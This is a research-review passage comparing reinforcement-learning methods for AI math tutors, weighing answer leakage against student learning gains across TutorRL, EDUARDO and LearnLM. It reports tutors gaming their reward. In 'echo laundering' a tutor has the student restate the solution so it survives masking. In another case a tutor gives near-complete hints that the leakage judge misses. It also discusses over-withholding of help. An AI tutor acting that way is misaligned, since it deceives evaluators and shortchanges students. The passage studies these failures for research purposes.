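A stronger penalty generally makes a tutor leak less, but the student tends to do worse on the test. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured both effects by training a seven-billion-parameter tutor with each of six penalty weights and testing each version on 500 held-out problems. They also trained it with the hard variant, which gives every rejected dialogue the same low reward, and with a version of it that leaves the student's success out of the reward.

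All the gains come from the same-problem test, and the leak rates from Gemma3-27B, which counts giving away either the answer or key steps.

| Tutor | Solve-rate gain (points) | Leaking dialogues | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
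| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Hard variant, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard variant without the solve-rate term | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

The teaching score comes from a model in MathTutorBench, a benchmark for AI tutors. The model rates the quality of the tutor's replies and was not used in training.

The tutors trained with weights from 0.5 to 1.5 do better than the untrained model in every column. The trade-off between leakage and student success appears only in comparisons between trained tutors.

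### The price of withholding

Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, leakage falls by 64.4 points and the gain by 5.3, so about 0.08 points of gain are lost for each point of leakage avoided. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, leakage falls by another 19.7 points and the gain by another 9.7, a loss of about 0.49 points of gain per point of leakage avoided.

In 1,000 dialogues, the first step would prevent 644 leaks but lose 53 correct solutions, or about twelve leaks prevented for each solution lost. The second would prevent 197 leaks but lose 97 correct solutions, or about two leaks prevented for each solution lost.

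It makes sense that the student's later success drops only slightly when the penalty is first increased. A tutor trained without a penalty gives solutions away even when the student could have solved the problem with less help, so many of its leaks add little to the student's score. Once those leaks are gone, the student depends on a larger share of the ones that remain. However, the drop would also be small if the tutor had replaced stating solutions outright with near-complete hints that the judge accepts.

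Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say their tutors trace a Pareto frontier. A tutor is on this frontier if no other tutor in the comparison does better on gain or leakage without doing worse on the other. The tutor trained at λ = 1.0 is not on it, because the tutors trained at 0.75 and 1.25 both have a higher gain and a lower leak rate. The next table lists the tutors on the frontier from the most leakage to the least.

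| Step along the frontier | Leakage avoided | Gain lost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| λ = 0.5 to λ = 1.25 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| λ = 1.25 to λ = 0.75 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.84 |
| λ = 0.75 to λ = 1.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 0.79 |
| λ = 1.5 to the hard variant without the solve-rate term | 2.0 | 13.6 | 6.8 |

The table leaves out the ordinary hard variant. That variant is on the frontier only because it leaks 0.1 points less than the tutor trained at λ = 1.5, and its gain is 8.6 points lower, so hardly anyone would choose it.

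The frontier rules out some tutors, but the choice among the rest depends on how bad the designer considers a leak, which cannot be determined from these measurements. A designer who would give up half a point of gain to avoid a point of leakage should accept the first two steps and stop at the tutor trained at λ = 1.25. One who would give up a full point of gain should go on to λ = 1.5.

### Differences between single runs

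Leakage rises from 10.6% at a penalty weight of λ = 0.75 to 18.4% at λ = 1.0 before falling again, so the penalty weight alone does not appear to determine the result. The student's gain is just as uneven, and at λ = 1.25 it is almost back to its level at λ = 0.5.

The limited number of test problems is unlikely to explain the 7.8-point difference between the two leak rates. With one dialogue for each of 500 problems, the rates have standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.7 points, so the difference is about 3.5 times its own standard error. The teaching score also dips at λ = 1.0, which suggests that this tutor really was worse.

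The gains are less precise. A success rate between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the standard error is at most about 2.2 points for each gain and about 3.2 points for the difference between two gains. This is consistent with the results of Macina and colleagues, who resampled their 494 test problems 10,000 times and found that same-problem gains were uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. The 4.4-point difference in gain between λ = 1.0 and λ = 1.25 could therefore be chance. Given this uncertainty, the trade-off ratio could be from zero to about 0.18 for the first step and from about 0.18 to 0.8 for the second.

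These calculations account only for chance in the choice of test problems. Training also involves chance, since the models generate words partly at random and a few lucky dialogues early on can steer a tutor towards a particular habit. Researchers usually measure the effect of this chance by repeating a run with different seeds, the numbers that start the random choices. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report no seeds or repeated runs, though they warn that simulated conversations add variance and can make training unstable.

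Scoring the tutors by the rewards they were trained on gives another sign of such variation. With λ = 1 in the reward, the tutor trained at that weight scores 24.7 − 18.4 = 6.3, while the tutors trained at 1.5 and 0.75 score 15.8 and 14.7. Training at λ = 1 therefore missed behavior that earns more of its own reward and that other runs found. Only two of the six weights, 0 and 1.5, produced the tutor that scores best under that weight. The comparison is rough, because the judges used in training also reject dialogues for style and GRPO does not simply maximize the average reward. But it suggests that some of these runs ended well short of the best tutor they could have produced.

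The runs at λ = 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25 give a rough estimate of the variation between runs. If all three weights truly lead to the same leak rate, the standard deviation is about 4 points, so two single runs would have to differ by about 11 points to be distinguished from chance variation. The drop from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5 easily exceeds this threshold, and the drop from 0.5 to 1.5 also exceeds it. The difference between 0.75 and 1.5 is too small, as are any differences that would make 0.75 the best compromise.

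Five runs at each weight would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points. At the estimated $400 per run, this would cost about $12,000 for all six weights.

### What the lost gain consists of

The student's gain falls by 9.7 points when λ increases from 0.5 to 1.5. This may be partly because the student copies less and partly because the tutor teaches less.

The leak rates give a rough idea of where the loss occurs. At λ = 0, leaking dialogues make up 89.5% of the total and the average gain is 36.2 points. Unless the other dialogues made the student worse, a leaking dialogue therefore raises the solve rate by at most about 40 points (36.2 / 0.895). Suppose this figure holds for the other tutors too:

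| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from leaking dialogues | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| Gain from accepted dialogues | 20.9 | 19.0 |
| Average gain within accepted dialogues | 27.9 | 20.1 |

With the stronger penalty, the total gain dropped from 30.9 to 21.2, and about three quarters of this loss comes from accepted dialogues that help the student less. If the penalty had only replaced leaking dialogues with accepted ones that helped as much as before, the gain would have dropped to about 28.5. The share of the loss from less helpful accepted dialogues is even larger if leaking dialogues raise the solve rate by less than 40 points.

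A student's success in an accepted dialogue can still come from good teaching or from a leak that the judge missed. In the earlier invented problem, a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, to 48 euros. Under a weak penalty, the tutor might tell the student to divide 48 by 0.96, and the judge might let this pass. Under a stronger penalty, the tutor asks whether both changes are 20% of the same amount, and the student doesn't find the answer. The score drops, although the student had only done a division under the weak penalty.

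With another student, the weakly penalized tutor might explain that the second 20% applies to a larger amount, and the student then sets up the equation alone. If a stronger penalty makes the tutor keep asking questions until the conversation runs out of turns, the score drops by just as much, but this time the student has missed an explanation that would have helped.

Both cases change a right answer to a wrong one on the same-problem test, so the test cannot measure how much a stronger penalty reduces learning.

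### LearnLM and the risk of withholding too much

LearnLM, Google's family of models specialized for teaching, is at the low-leakage end of the frontier. In tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked in 0.9% of dialogues and raised the solve rate by 4.3 points. Its predecessor, LearnLM 1.5 Pro, leaked in 2.6% and raised the solve rate by 1.5 points.

The student fails about 75% of attempts when it works alone. LearnLM 2.0 turned about one in seventeen of these failures into a success, while the tutor trained at λ = 1.5 turned more than one in four. Moving from that tutor to LearnLM 2.0 would reduce leakage by 4.5 points and the student's gain by 16.9 points, a loss of almost 4 points of gain for each point of leakage avoided.

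Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may penalize leaking too heavily, which would limit its usefulness to students who need more direct guidance. This is plausible, but they print no LearnLM dialogue that would show what went wrong. LearnLM was also at a disadvantage because the TutorRL tutors had been trained with the same student and leakage prompt used in the evaluation, and LearnLM had not. A patient tutor may also need more than the 16 turns allowed.

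LearnLM 2.0 received the highest teaching score in the comparison, 6.8, against 4.4 for the tutor trained at λ = 1.5. None of the tutors trained on this score. LearnLM 2.0's replies evidently looked like good teaching, yet the student's gain was low, which suggests that a tutor can ask good questions without improving this student's performance much.

A low gain on the same-problem test is more informative than a high one, which can come from copying. A student that understood the method should be able to solve the problem it just discussed, so a gain near zero is evidence that this student learned little. The same result may be weaker evidence about a person, who might keep thinking after the conversation ends.

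The low gain of one TutorRL tutor is easier to explain because its reward left out the solve rate. It was trained with the hard variant, which without that term rewards only dialogues that the judges accept, apart from small bonuses for format. The tutor leaked less than the untrained model, in 3.4% of dialogues, but it also raised the solve rate less, by 7.6 points compared with 11.3. Restoring the solve-rate term increased the gain to 12.6 points, and to 20.5 when the tutor could also plan in hidden text, while leakage stayed below 7%.

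### Stronger tutors get better terms

The reductions in later success above come from one small tutor and one student. A tutor that better understands the problem and the student's mistake can often help without revealing the solution, so withholding it should reduce the student's later success less.

In the study by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the untrained models Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-4o leaked at almost the same rate, in 34.6% and 35.2% of dialogues, but Qwen2.5-3B raised the solve rate by 5.2 points and GPT-4o by 33.1 points. DeepSeek V3 produced a larger gain and leaked less than the TutorRL tutor trained with no penalty (λ = 0), so that tutor is on the frontier only if the comparison excludes larger models.

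Larger models give more correct answers, however, and without training against leakage they also reveal more of them. Among the untrained Qwen2.5 models, the gain rises from 11.3 points with 7 billion parameters to 29.3 with 14 billion and 38.7 with 72 billion, and leakage rises from 29.3% to 41.9% and 61.0%.

PedagogicalRL-Thinking, a method by Lee and colleagues that also rewards the quality of the tutor's hidden reasoning, provides a further comparison. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the tutor leaked the answer, using nearly the same rule as TutorRL, and the student's gains were measured with the same-problem test.

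| Tutor | Training | Gain (points) | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no hidden reasoning | λ = 0.75 | 12.0 | 30.0% |
| 8B reasoning model, ordinary prompt | λ = 0.75 | 28.1 | 18.0% |
| 8B reasoning model, teaching prompt and reasoning reward | λ = 0.75 | 29.4 | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary prompt | None | 29.0 | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus, ordinary prompt | None | 33.0 | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ordinary prompt | None | 1.0 | 39.0% |

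At the same weight, the best reasoning tutor has more than twice the gain of the non-reasoning one and just over half the leakage. Lee and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to hidden reasoning, but the reasoning tutor also starts from a newer model specialized for reasoning. Lee and colleagues do not report how either starting model tutors before training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of reasoning, mathematical ability and training.

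When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried hidden reasoning with the same starting model, it raised the gain from 12.6 to 20.5 points with the hard variant. But at λ = 1.5, it lowered the gain from 21.2 to 17.0 points and slightly raised leakage. The choice of starting model may therefore explain much of the difference that Lee and colleagues found.

Their non-reasoning tutor is also a partial test of whether the TutorRL results can be repeated. It has the same starting model, student, problem collection and penalty weight as the TutorRL tutor that gained 25.3 points with 10.6% leakage, yet it gained 12.0 points with 30.0% leakage. Those figures are almost the same as TutorRL's for the untrained model, as if training had almost no effect. The two groups used different judges and training software, so this is not an exact replication, but the same penalty weight evidently does not guarantee a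 similar tutor.

The results for the untrained models need some caution. GPT-5.2 combines a 29-point gain with no measured leakage, which suggests that withholding the solution need not reduce the student's gain as much as it seems to with LearnLM. But the judge rated only half of GPT-5.2's replies as helpful, compared with 77.6% for the best trained tutor, and may have missed subtle leaks. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is hard to believe and may reflect a problem in the setup, since a strong model that gives away 39% of solutions should raise the student's score by more than one point. Macina and colleagues tested its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a same-problem gain of 0.41 with 5% leakage, even with the tutor's words hidden during the test.

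EDUARDO shows the effect of tutor ability more clearly because Macina and colleagues trained all sizes with the same settings. Under their stricter leakage rule, the 4B tutor leaked in 31% of dialogues after training and had a same-problem gain of 0.37, compared with 9% and 0.46 for the 27B tutor. However, the 27B model already leaked in only 9% of dialogues before training and had a gain of 0.44, so the larger tutor's advantage came mostly from its starting model.

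The judge scores from Chang and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they trained PEARL, completeness rose slightly, from 92.2 to 94.7, while leakage control improved greatly. Among the models they compared, Gemini-3-Flash had the highest completeness score, 98.6, and the best leakage control. The scores don't include a test of the student, but they give no evidence that avoiding leaks must leave the lesson incomplete.

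### Choosing a leak rate instead of a weight

Since the same weight can lead to very different leak rates, a designer might prefer to set the leak rate and let the training program find the weight. In its simplest form, such a program updates λ after every batch:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured leak rate − target))

With a leakage target of 10% and a step size of 2, a batch with 25% leakage raises the penalty λ by 0.3, and a batch with 5% lowers it by 0.1. If a run starts leaking more, its penalty grows until the tutor leaks less, which could remove some of the unevenness in the TutorRL series.

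*Leash* (2025) uses an adaptive weight of this kind to keep the responses of reasoning models under a length limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the weight λ rose until about step 150, then fell as the responses became short enough. The average length dropped from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000. A version with a constant weight eventually met the limit almost every time too, but the adaptive version got there faster and was more stable.

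No published tutor seems to have been trained with a target leak rate. Leakage would be harder to control than length, because a program can count tokens exactly but needs a judge to detect leaks. If the tutor switches to hints that the judge misses, the measured rate falls and the program lowers λ, although the tutor gives away as much as before. The measured rate is also noisy, with a standard error of at least 2.6 points in a batch of 128 dialogues when the true rate is 10%, so the program would need to average over several batches. Once λ is very large, raising it further may not bring the tutor closer to the target, because GRPO largely cancels the effect.

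*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on training models to be helpful without being harmful, argues that adaptive weights guarantee only that a model meets its limit on average. A tutor could meet a 10% leakage target by revealing the answers to the hardest tenth of problems and no others. That might be reasonable if students cannot solve those problems any other way, but it could also leave the students who most need teaching with only answers.

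The paper proposes a fixed-weight penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds a threshold. For a tutor, this could mean penalizing leaks on a problem only when more than one of its eight dialogues leaks. The designer would have to subtract the penalty from the rewards of the leaking dialogues alone, because GRPO would cancel a penalty shared by all eight. The tutor would then receive no penalty for an occasional leak, which leaves room for direct help but also lets the tutor learn to leak up to the threshold.

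## Testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

A fixed or adaptive penalty discourages the tutor from revealing solutions, but the test still rewards it for doing so. EDUARDO, which Macina and colleagues published in October 2026, changes the test. The student gets a new problem, and the environment hides everything the tutor wrote, so the tutor can raise its reward only through what the student writes in its own turns. EDUARDO also replaces the penalty weight with two gates.

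### Making the pairs of problems

Each training problem needs a variant that uses the same method but has a different answer. Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 10,000 training problems and 500 test problems, giving each one new numbers, a new story or both. The model then solved each variant in a fresh context, without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the variant only if the two answers matched. This catches one-off mistakes, but not an error that the model makes both times.

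The simulated student, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then attempted each original and each variant sixteen times without help. Macina and colleagues rejected variants that it solved more than 75% of the time, since these leave little room for improvement. They also rejected variants whose solve rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points. They count 8,671 pairs in the dataset, 8,238 for training and 433 for testing, excluding pairs that the student never or almost always solves. Their evaluations, however, use all 494 test problems that have a variant.

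On average the student solves 28.9% of the training originals and 28.0% of the variants. The two rates correlate at about 0.65, so a variant can still be clearly harder or easier than its original. This does little harm because the reward compares the student's earlier and later success on the same variant.

Some variants are very close to their originals. One original asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 = 53. Its variant asks the same about 34,034, whose factors are 2, 7, 11, 13 and 17, with a sum of 50. Remembering only the answer 53 doesn't help the student with the variant. But if the student wrote out the factors of 85,085 in its own turns, it already has four of the five it needs, even if the tutor found them.

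### How one dialogue gets its score

The tutor sees the original problem but neither the answer key nor the variant. It can send up to eleven messages. When the dialogue ends, the environment replaces each tutor message with "(hidden)", so the student model still reads a conversation with alternating turns. The student then attempts the variant sixteen times with only this masked conversation as context.

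If the student's solve rate on the variant has risen, the gain is the share of the available room that it covered:

gain = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 25% to 50% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%, because each covers a third of the remaining distance to 100%. If the rate falls, the gain is the new rate minus the old one, which is negative.

A positive gain shrinks if the tutor is long-winded. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens for visible text and 512 for hidden thinking. Tokens in a message of t tokens that exceeds its budget T count at a reduced rate:

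rate = 1 / (1 + ((t − T) / T)²)

The environment averages this rate separately over all the tutor's visible tokens and all its thinking tokens, then multiplies the gain by both averages. Averaging over tokens rather than messages prevents a tutor from offsetting a lecture with short filler messages.

The last step applies the two gates. One uses the leakage rule described earlier to reject dialogues in which the tutor reveals the solution, and the other checks factual correctness. If a dialogue fails either gate, the reward is −0.2 regardless of what the student learned.

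The pair of root problems from the discussion of analogous problems can serve as an example. Alone, the student solves the variant in 6 of 16 attempts, or 37.5%. Suppose that after an invented dialogue it solves the variant in 11 of 16, or 68.75%. The rise is 31.25 points out of a possible 62.5, so the gain is 0.5. If all the tutor's messages stay within budget, the reward is also 0.5.

Suppose the tutor wrote three messages of 100, 100 and 300 tokens. The last message is twice the budget, so each of its tokens counts for half, and the average is (100 + 100 + 150) / 500 = 0.7. If the thinking is within budget, the reward drops to 0.35. The table shows other outcomes for the same problem.

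| Dialogue | Correct on the variant | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both gates, short messages | 11 of 16 | 0.5 |
| Passes both gates, one message of 300 tokens | 11 of 16 | 0.35 |
| Passes both gates, no change | 6 of 16 | 0 |
| Passes both gates, student does worse | 4 of 16 | −0.125 |
| Passes both gates, student does much worse | 2 of 16 | −0.25 |
| Fails either gate | Any number | −0.2 |

In the last two rows, an honest dialogue that badly confuses the student scores lower than a leak. This can happen only when the student's earlier solve rate is above 20%. The median rate for the training variants is 18.8%, so it cannot happen on most problems.

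Training compares sixteen dialogues on the same problem, twice as many as in TutorRL. The algorithm, DPPO, is a variant of GRPO that Macina and colleagues chose because it is more stable over long conversations.

### Echo laundering

Hiding the tutor's words prevents the student from using them in the test, unless the student has repeated them. In the root problem, a tutor could explain that m² − 2m equals 7, so the answer is 7 + 1 = 8, and then ask the student to write this out. The environment hides the explanation but keeps the student's copy, which serves as a worked example for the variant. Macina and colleagues saw this echo laundering during development.

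In TutorRL's test, the student can copy the solution directly from the tutor's message, so the tutor doesn't need to have the student repeat it first. When the tutor's words are hidden, the student can still copy the solution from that repetition, so masking encourages this kind of leak.

The leakage gate stops the crudest form of leakage, in which the tutor states the final answer before the student has written it. It is less suited to catching a tutor that waits for a first attempt and then supplies one step at a time for the student to repeat. Macina and colleagues therefore added a rule against "dictated speech", which rejects dialogues in which the tutor asks the student to repeat what it supplied rather than reason independently.

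The rule is part of the correctness gate, which also rejects a tutor that makes a false statement, confirms a wrong step, rejects a correct one or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. TutorRL's calculator dialogue, in which the tutor congratulated the student on the wrong answer 81, should fail it. The gate also rejects a tutor that produces garbled output or never engages with the problem. The last criterion covers the empty turns that Macina and colleagues also saw during development.

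Macina and colleagues do not report how often echo laundering occurred or how much the rule against dictation reduced it, so the rule's effectiveness is unknown. The rule depends on the judge detecting when the tutor asks the student to repeat something. A compliant student may restate the tutor's step without being asked, and the mask does not hide that restatement either.

The request can also look like good teaching. "Can you explain why that works?" draws out the student's own reasoning if the student found the step, but if the tutor supplied it, the question gets the student to present the tutor's reasoning as their own. Macina and colleagues take the increase in the 27B tutor's requests for justification as a sign that the reward leads tutors to a sound teaching method, since written reasoning is what the student can reuse. But the student can reuse the text equally well whoever thought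 of it, so the number of requests alone doesn't show whose reasoning the student wrote down.

The paper's printed example offers some reassurance, because the student working with the trained tutor supplied the content. The student has to decide which of two sequences is arithmetic, one that adds 2 each time or one that doubles. The trained tutor asks for the key difference between them, and the student describes both rules and names each type of sequence. The untrained model explains the difference itself and tells the student which option to check.

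*UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to earlier rewards, that counting only correct output does not distinguish a student that understands from one that echoes the teacher. *UCO* therefore scores each tutor message. A second model writes several correct possible next replies from the student, and the tutor's reward is higher if the student model assigns one of them a high probability and if the student's actual reply resembles one.

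But the student model has just read the tutor's message, so this score should also rise when the tutor tells it the step. A second reward in Wei and colleagues' method discourages this. It ranks help on five levels, from open-ended prompts to full solutions of similar problems, finds the level at which a correct reply is most probable, and favors help one level below that. This reward limits how much the tutor helps, and EDUARDO's mask restricts what the student can carry into the test. Neither identifies who first had an idea, which echo laundering obscures.

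### Why the gates need no balancing weight

In TutorRL the designer has to set λ high enough to cancel what telling adds to the test score. EDUARDO's test is meant to make telling add nothing. Suppose telling and guiding lead to the same gain g, and the dialogue fails the gates with probability p. The average reward is then

(1 − p) · g − 0.2 · p

and guidance leads by

(p for telling − p for guiding) · (g + 0.2)

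This is positive whenever the gates reject telling more often than they reject guidance. It contains no break-even weight, so Macina and colleagues can use one setting for every model size. They call the two requirements constraints and say that nothing in the reward conflicts with them.

Guidance's lead over a near-complete hint can still be small. If both produce a gain of 0.24, and the gates catch the hint 10% of the time but never catch guidance, the hint scores only 0.044 less on average. Chance variation in the student's sixteen attempts shifts the score of a single dialogue by about 0.17, so training would need many dialogues to detect the difference. If the hint also raised the gain to more than about 0.29, it would score higher than guidance. In the earlier invented example of the weighted penalty, a hint caught equally often scored higher until λ reached 4. EDUARDO greatly reduces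 the advantage of leaks that the judge misses, provided that telling adds little to the score.

### Removing one part at a time

Macina and colleagues tested this by retraining the 4B tutor with one part removed each time. Without the gates, only the student's gain and the length budgets determine the reward. Without the near-transfer test, the student is tested on the original problem, with the tutor's words still hidden. Without masking, the student attempts the variant with the whole dialogue visible. The table gives the results on the 494 test problems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro judging leakage.

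| Training | Gain on the variant | Leaking dialogues (95% interval) | Empty tutor turns | Dialogues cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | +0.25 | 31% (27–35) | 4% | 11% |
| No gates | +0.23 | 61% (57–65) | 3% | 5% |
| No near-transfer test | +0.23 | 47% (43–52) | 4% | 10% |
| No masking | +0.24 | 13% (10–16) | 27% | 40% |

The tutor trained without gates reveals the solution in twice as many dialogues as the one trained with the full recipe, but the student's gains after the two are nearly identical, each with an uncertainty of about ±0.04. According to Macina and colleagues, the student gains about 0.24 whether it constructs the answer or copies it.

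Their explanation is that telling no longer raises the reward but doesn't lower it either, and "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". If telling and guiding have the same average reward, training favors neither, so a model that tended to explain solutions at the start will keep doing so. Changing the test removes the incentive to tell, but an incentive to stop has to come from something else.

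*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect this. It compares reinforcement learning with training on fixed examples, and finds that when a new task has many solutions, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to settle on one close to the original model. The study tested whether models forget earlier skills, not whether tutors keep bad habits, but the two questions are related. In EDUARDO the effect would have to come from the updates themselves, because Macina and colleagues switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

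To check the explanation one would want to know how often the 4B model told solutions before training. Its measured leak rate was 17%, which would suggest that training without gates made it worse. But 70% of the untrained model's turns reached the student empty, because its hidden thinking used up the token limit, and an empty message cannot leak. A rough correction is to ask how likely each visible message is to leak, if all have the same chance:

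chance per message = 1 − (1 − leak rate)^(1/n)

where n is the average number of visible tutor messages in a dialogue. The untrained model sent about 1.3 visible messages per dialogue, so its 17% corresponds to 13% per message. The tutor trained without gates sent about 6.2, and its 61% corresponds to 14%. The two are nearly equal, as they should be if training left the habit alone. With the full recipe, the chance falls to 4.5%. This is only a crude estimate, since messages differ and the untrained model probably managed to reply mostly on easier problems.

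Telling may not have been neutral either, because the length budgets give it a small advantage if it takes less thought than guiding. The tutor trained without gates used 398 thinking tokens per turn, under the budget of 512, while the tutor trained with the full recipe used 544.

The equal gains could also mean that the test is insensitive to tutoring. The untrained 4B model produced a gain of 0.10 although most of its messages were empty. Tutors that hand over the solution in 83–93% of dialogues, including TutorRL's, still produce gains of 0.13 to 0.14 in this environment. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, and they advise against ranking tutors by it. They don't report a run in which the tutor never says anything useful, which would measure how much of the gain comes from those attempts.

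Removing parts of the recipe did affect other measures. MathTutorBench's rating model compared each tutor's next message with the human teacher's at the same point in MathDial, a collection of tutoring dialogues. It rated the full-recipe tutor's message above the teacher's in 78% of cases, compared with 65% without the gates, 65% without masking and 56% without the near-transfer test. On a second collection, Eedi, removing the gates did not lower the share, which was 72% with them and 74% without.

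#### The 13% without masking

The tutor trained without masking has the lowest leak rate in the table, but that figure is unreliable for the same reason as the untrained model's. The student received an empty message in 27% of this tutor's turns, and 40% of its dialogues ran out of tokens before they ended. The low rate therefore does not show that masking causes leaks.

The empty turns don't explain the whole gap. By the formula above, each visible message had a 2.6% chance of leaking. If this tutor had sent as many visible messages as the full-recipe tutor, its leak rate would have been about 19% instead of 13%, still below 31%. But the missing messages are probably not typical. The tutor is most likely to exceed its thinking limit on hard problems, where it would also be most likely to give the solution away, and a dialogue that stops early has no late messages in which to leak. Macina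 and colleagues mark the figure as understated, and it is not a good reason to show the student the tutor's words during the test.

#### More leakage on the original problem

Without the near-transfer test, leakage rises from 31% to 47% even with both gates in force, so the gates alone do not determine leakage. One possible reason is that a student tested on the original problem only needs the answer to appear in its own earlier turns, so a leak that the judge misses and the student repeats earns the tutor more reward.

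If so, this did little to raise the tutor's gain on the original problem, which was 0.40, compared with 0.37 for the full recipe. That difference is within the margin of error. The difference in leakage could also be due to chance in the training run.

That possibility applies to every comparison here. Macina and colleagues trained each version once, with one seed and at one model size, and evaluated one checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training. The intervals in the table account only for uncertainty from the choice of test problems. In the TutorRL series, a difference between two single runs had to reach roughly 11 points to exceed chance variation. EDUARDO uses a different algorithm and model, so this threshold is at best a guide. The 30-point difference between training with and without gates is well above it, while the 16-point difference on the near-transfer test is only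 modestly above it.

Removing the gates removes every rule at once, including the ones on mathematical errors and dictated speech. The jump to 61% shows that the gates together hold leakage down, but measuring the effect of the leakage judge alone would require a run with only the correctness gate.

Macina and colleagues say the experiment identifies which behavior each part affects but does not establish that each part is necessary. The order could change at other sizes, with a student less compliant than Llama, or later in training.

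### Leakage by model size

The table compares the EDUARDO tutors of all four sizes with their base models and includes the same rough estimate of the chance that a visible message leaks the answer.

| Tutor | Leaking dialogues, before | After | Empty turns, before | Leak per visible message, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17% | 31% | 70% | 13% | 4.5% |
| 9B | 23% | 25% | 20% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
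| 14B | 98% | 32% | 8% | 48% | 6.7% |
| 27B | 9% | 9% | 1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Only the 14B tutor clearly leaked solutions in fewer dialogues after training. Its base model, Qwen3-14B, gave the solution away in almost every dialogue, while the trained tutor did so in about a third. The student's gain on the original problem, again measured with the tutor's words hidden, rose from 0.20 with the base model to 0.43 with the trained tutor. The base model's gain is probably somewhat understated because 26% of its dialogues ran out of tokens. Even so, a tutor can evidently give away far fewer solutions without leaving the student worse off on this test.

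The 14B result is also notable because the gates provided little training signal at first. If the training judge had rejected dialogues at the 98% rate, independently of each other, all sixteen dialogues would have failed in about 70% of groups. The tutor learns nothing from such groups, as under TutorRL's hard variant, but it learned enough from the remaining groups, in which an occasional dialogue passed.

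Leak rates per dialogue rose after training at both 4B and 9B. The increase at 9B, from 23% to 25%, is within the margin of error, and Macina and colleagues reject the comparison at 4B because of the empty turns. The estimated leak rate per visible message fell by about two thirds at 4B and two fifths at 9B, so training probably did make these tutors reveal less in the messages they did write. But students see whole dialogues, and after training more than a quarter of those contain a leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash leak in 5–7% of dialogues in the same environment.

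The table also does not isolate the effect of model size. The 14B tutor leaks more than the 9B one, but it comes from an older model generation with a different architecture, so the model it was trained from may matter more than its number of parameters.

Training did not change how often the 27B tutor leaked answers, and Macina and colleagues say that leakage in this model family held steady rather than fell. Yet after the same training, the 27B tutor gave answers far less often in the replays of human tutoring sessions mentioned earlier. Those replays come from TutorMoments, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2 in which teachers marked whether key moments in recorded sessions called for support or for a push for rigor.

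The prompts may be one reason for the difference. EDUARDO's tutor prompt forbids stating the answer before the student reaches it, and a capable model may largely follow this instruction without training. The replays used a plain prompt that left out the benchmark's criteria. When Macina and colleagues added those criteria to the prompt, the base model's mix of teaching moves changed a great deal, but the trained tutor's mix hardly changed. If a model can already withhold the answer when told to, the main effect of training may be that it does so without being told.

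## Measuring leakage after training

In 2025, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that the untrained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked the solution in 29.3% of dialogues, while tutors trained with a penalty leaked it in 3.4% to 25.1%. In 2026, Macina and colleagues found leakage in 92.9% of dialogues with the same untrained model and 82.8% with TutorRL-7B, the published tutor from the 2025 study.

Random variation in the choice of problems cannot explain gaps this large. The 95% interval for the untrained model in the 2026 test is 90.7% to 95.1%. Both studies used about 500 BigMath problems and the same student model, so the gaps must come mainly from how they ran or judged the dialogues.

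### Why the two tests disagree

| | TutorRL test (2025) | EDUARDO test (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a leak | Giving the answer upfront, or solving key steps without involving the student | Stating the answer before the student does, naming the key method before any attempt, or laying out the whole solution |
| Judge | Gemma3-27B, apparently without the correct answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the correct answer |
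| Tutor's prompt | Forbids revealing the answer | Probably EDUARDO's own, which also forbids naming the method before an attempt |
| Who starts | Student or tutor, at random | Student, with initial thoughts or questions |
| Longest dialogue | 8 tutor messages | 11 tutor messages |

Dialogue length explains little of the difference between the 29.3% and 92.9% leak rates. If each of eight tutor messages had the same chance of leaking, a rate of 29.3% per dialogue would mean 4.2% per message. At that rate, about 38% of dialogues with 11 tutor messages would contain a leak, and it would take about 61 messages to reach 92.9%. The stricter prompt should have lowered the leak rate, if it had any effect.

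The choice of judge could matter far more. Kadir had three Gemini models judge the same 480 tutoring conversations. One found leakage in 275 of them (57%), another in 41 (9%) and the third in 16 (3%). That range is almost as wide as the gap between the two studies, even though all three judges came from the same developer.

The rules also differ when the student has a wrong answer and the tutor corrects it by stating the right one. This probably happens in many dialogues, because the student model fails most of these problems alone. TutorRL's rule allows a tutor to correct mistakes, but EDUARDO's rule counts this as a leak because the student had not yet written the correct answer.

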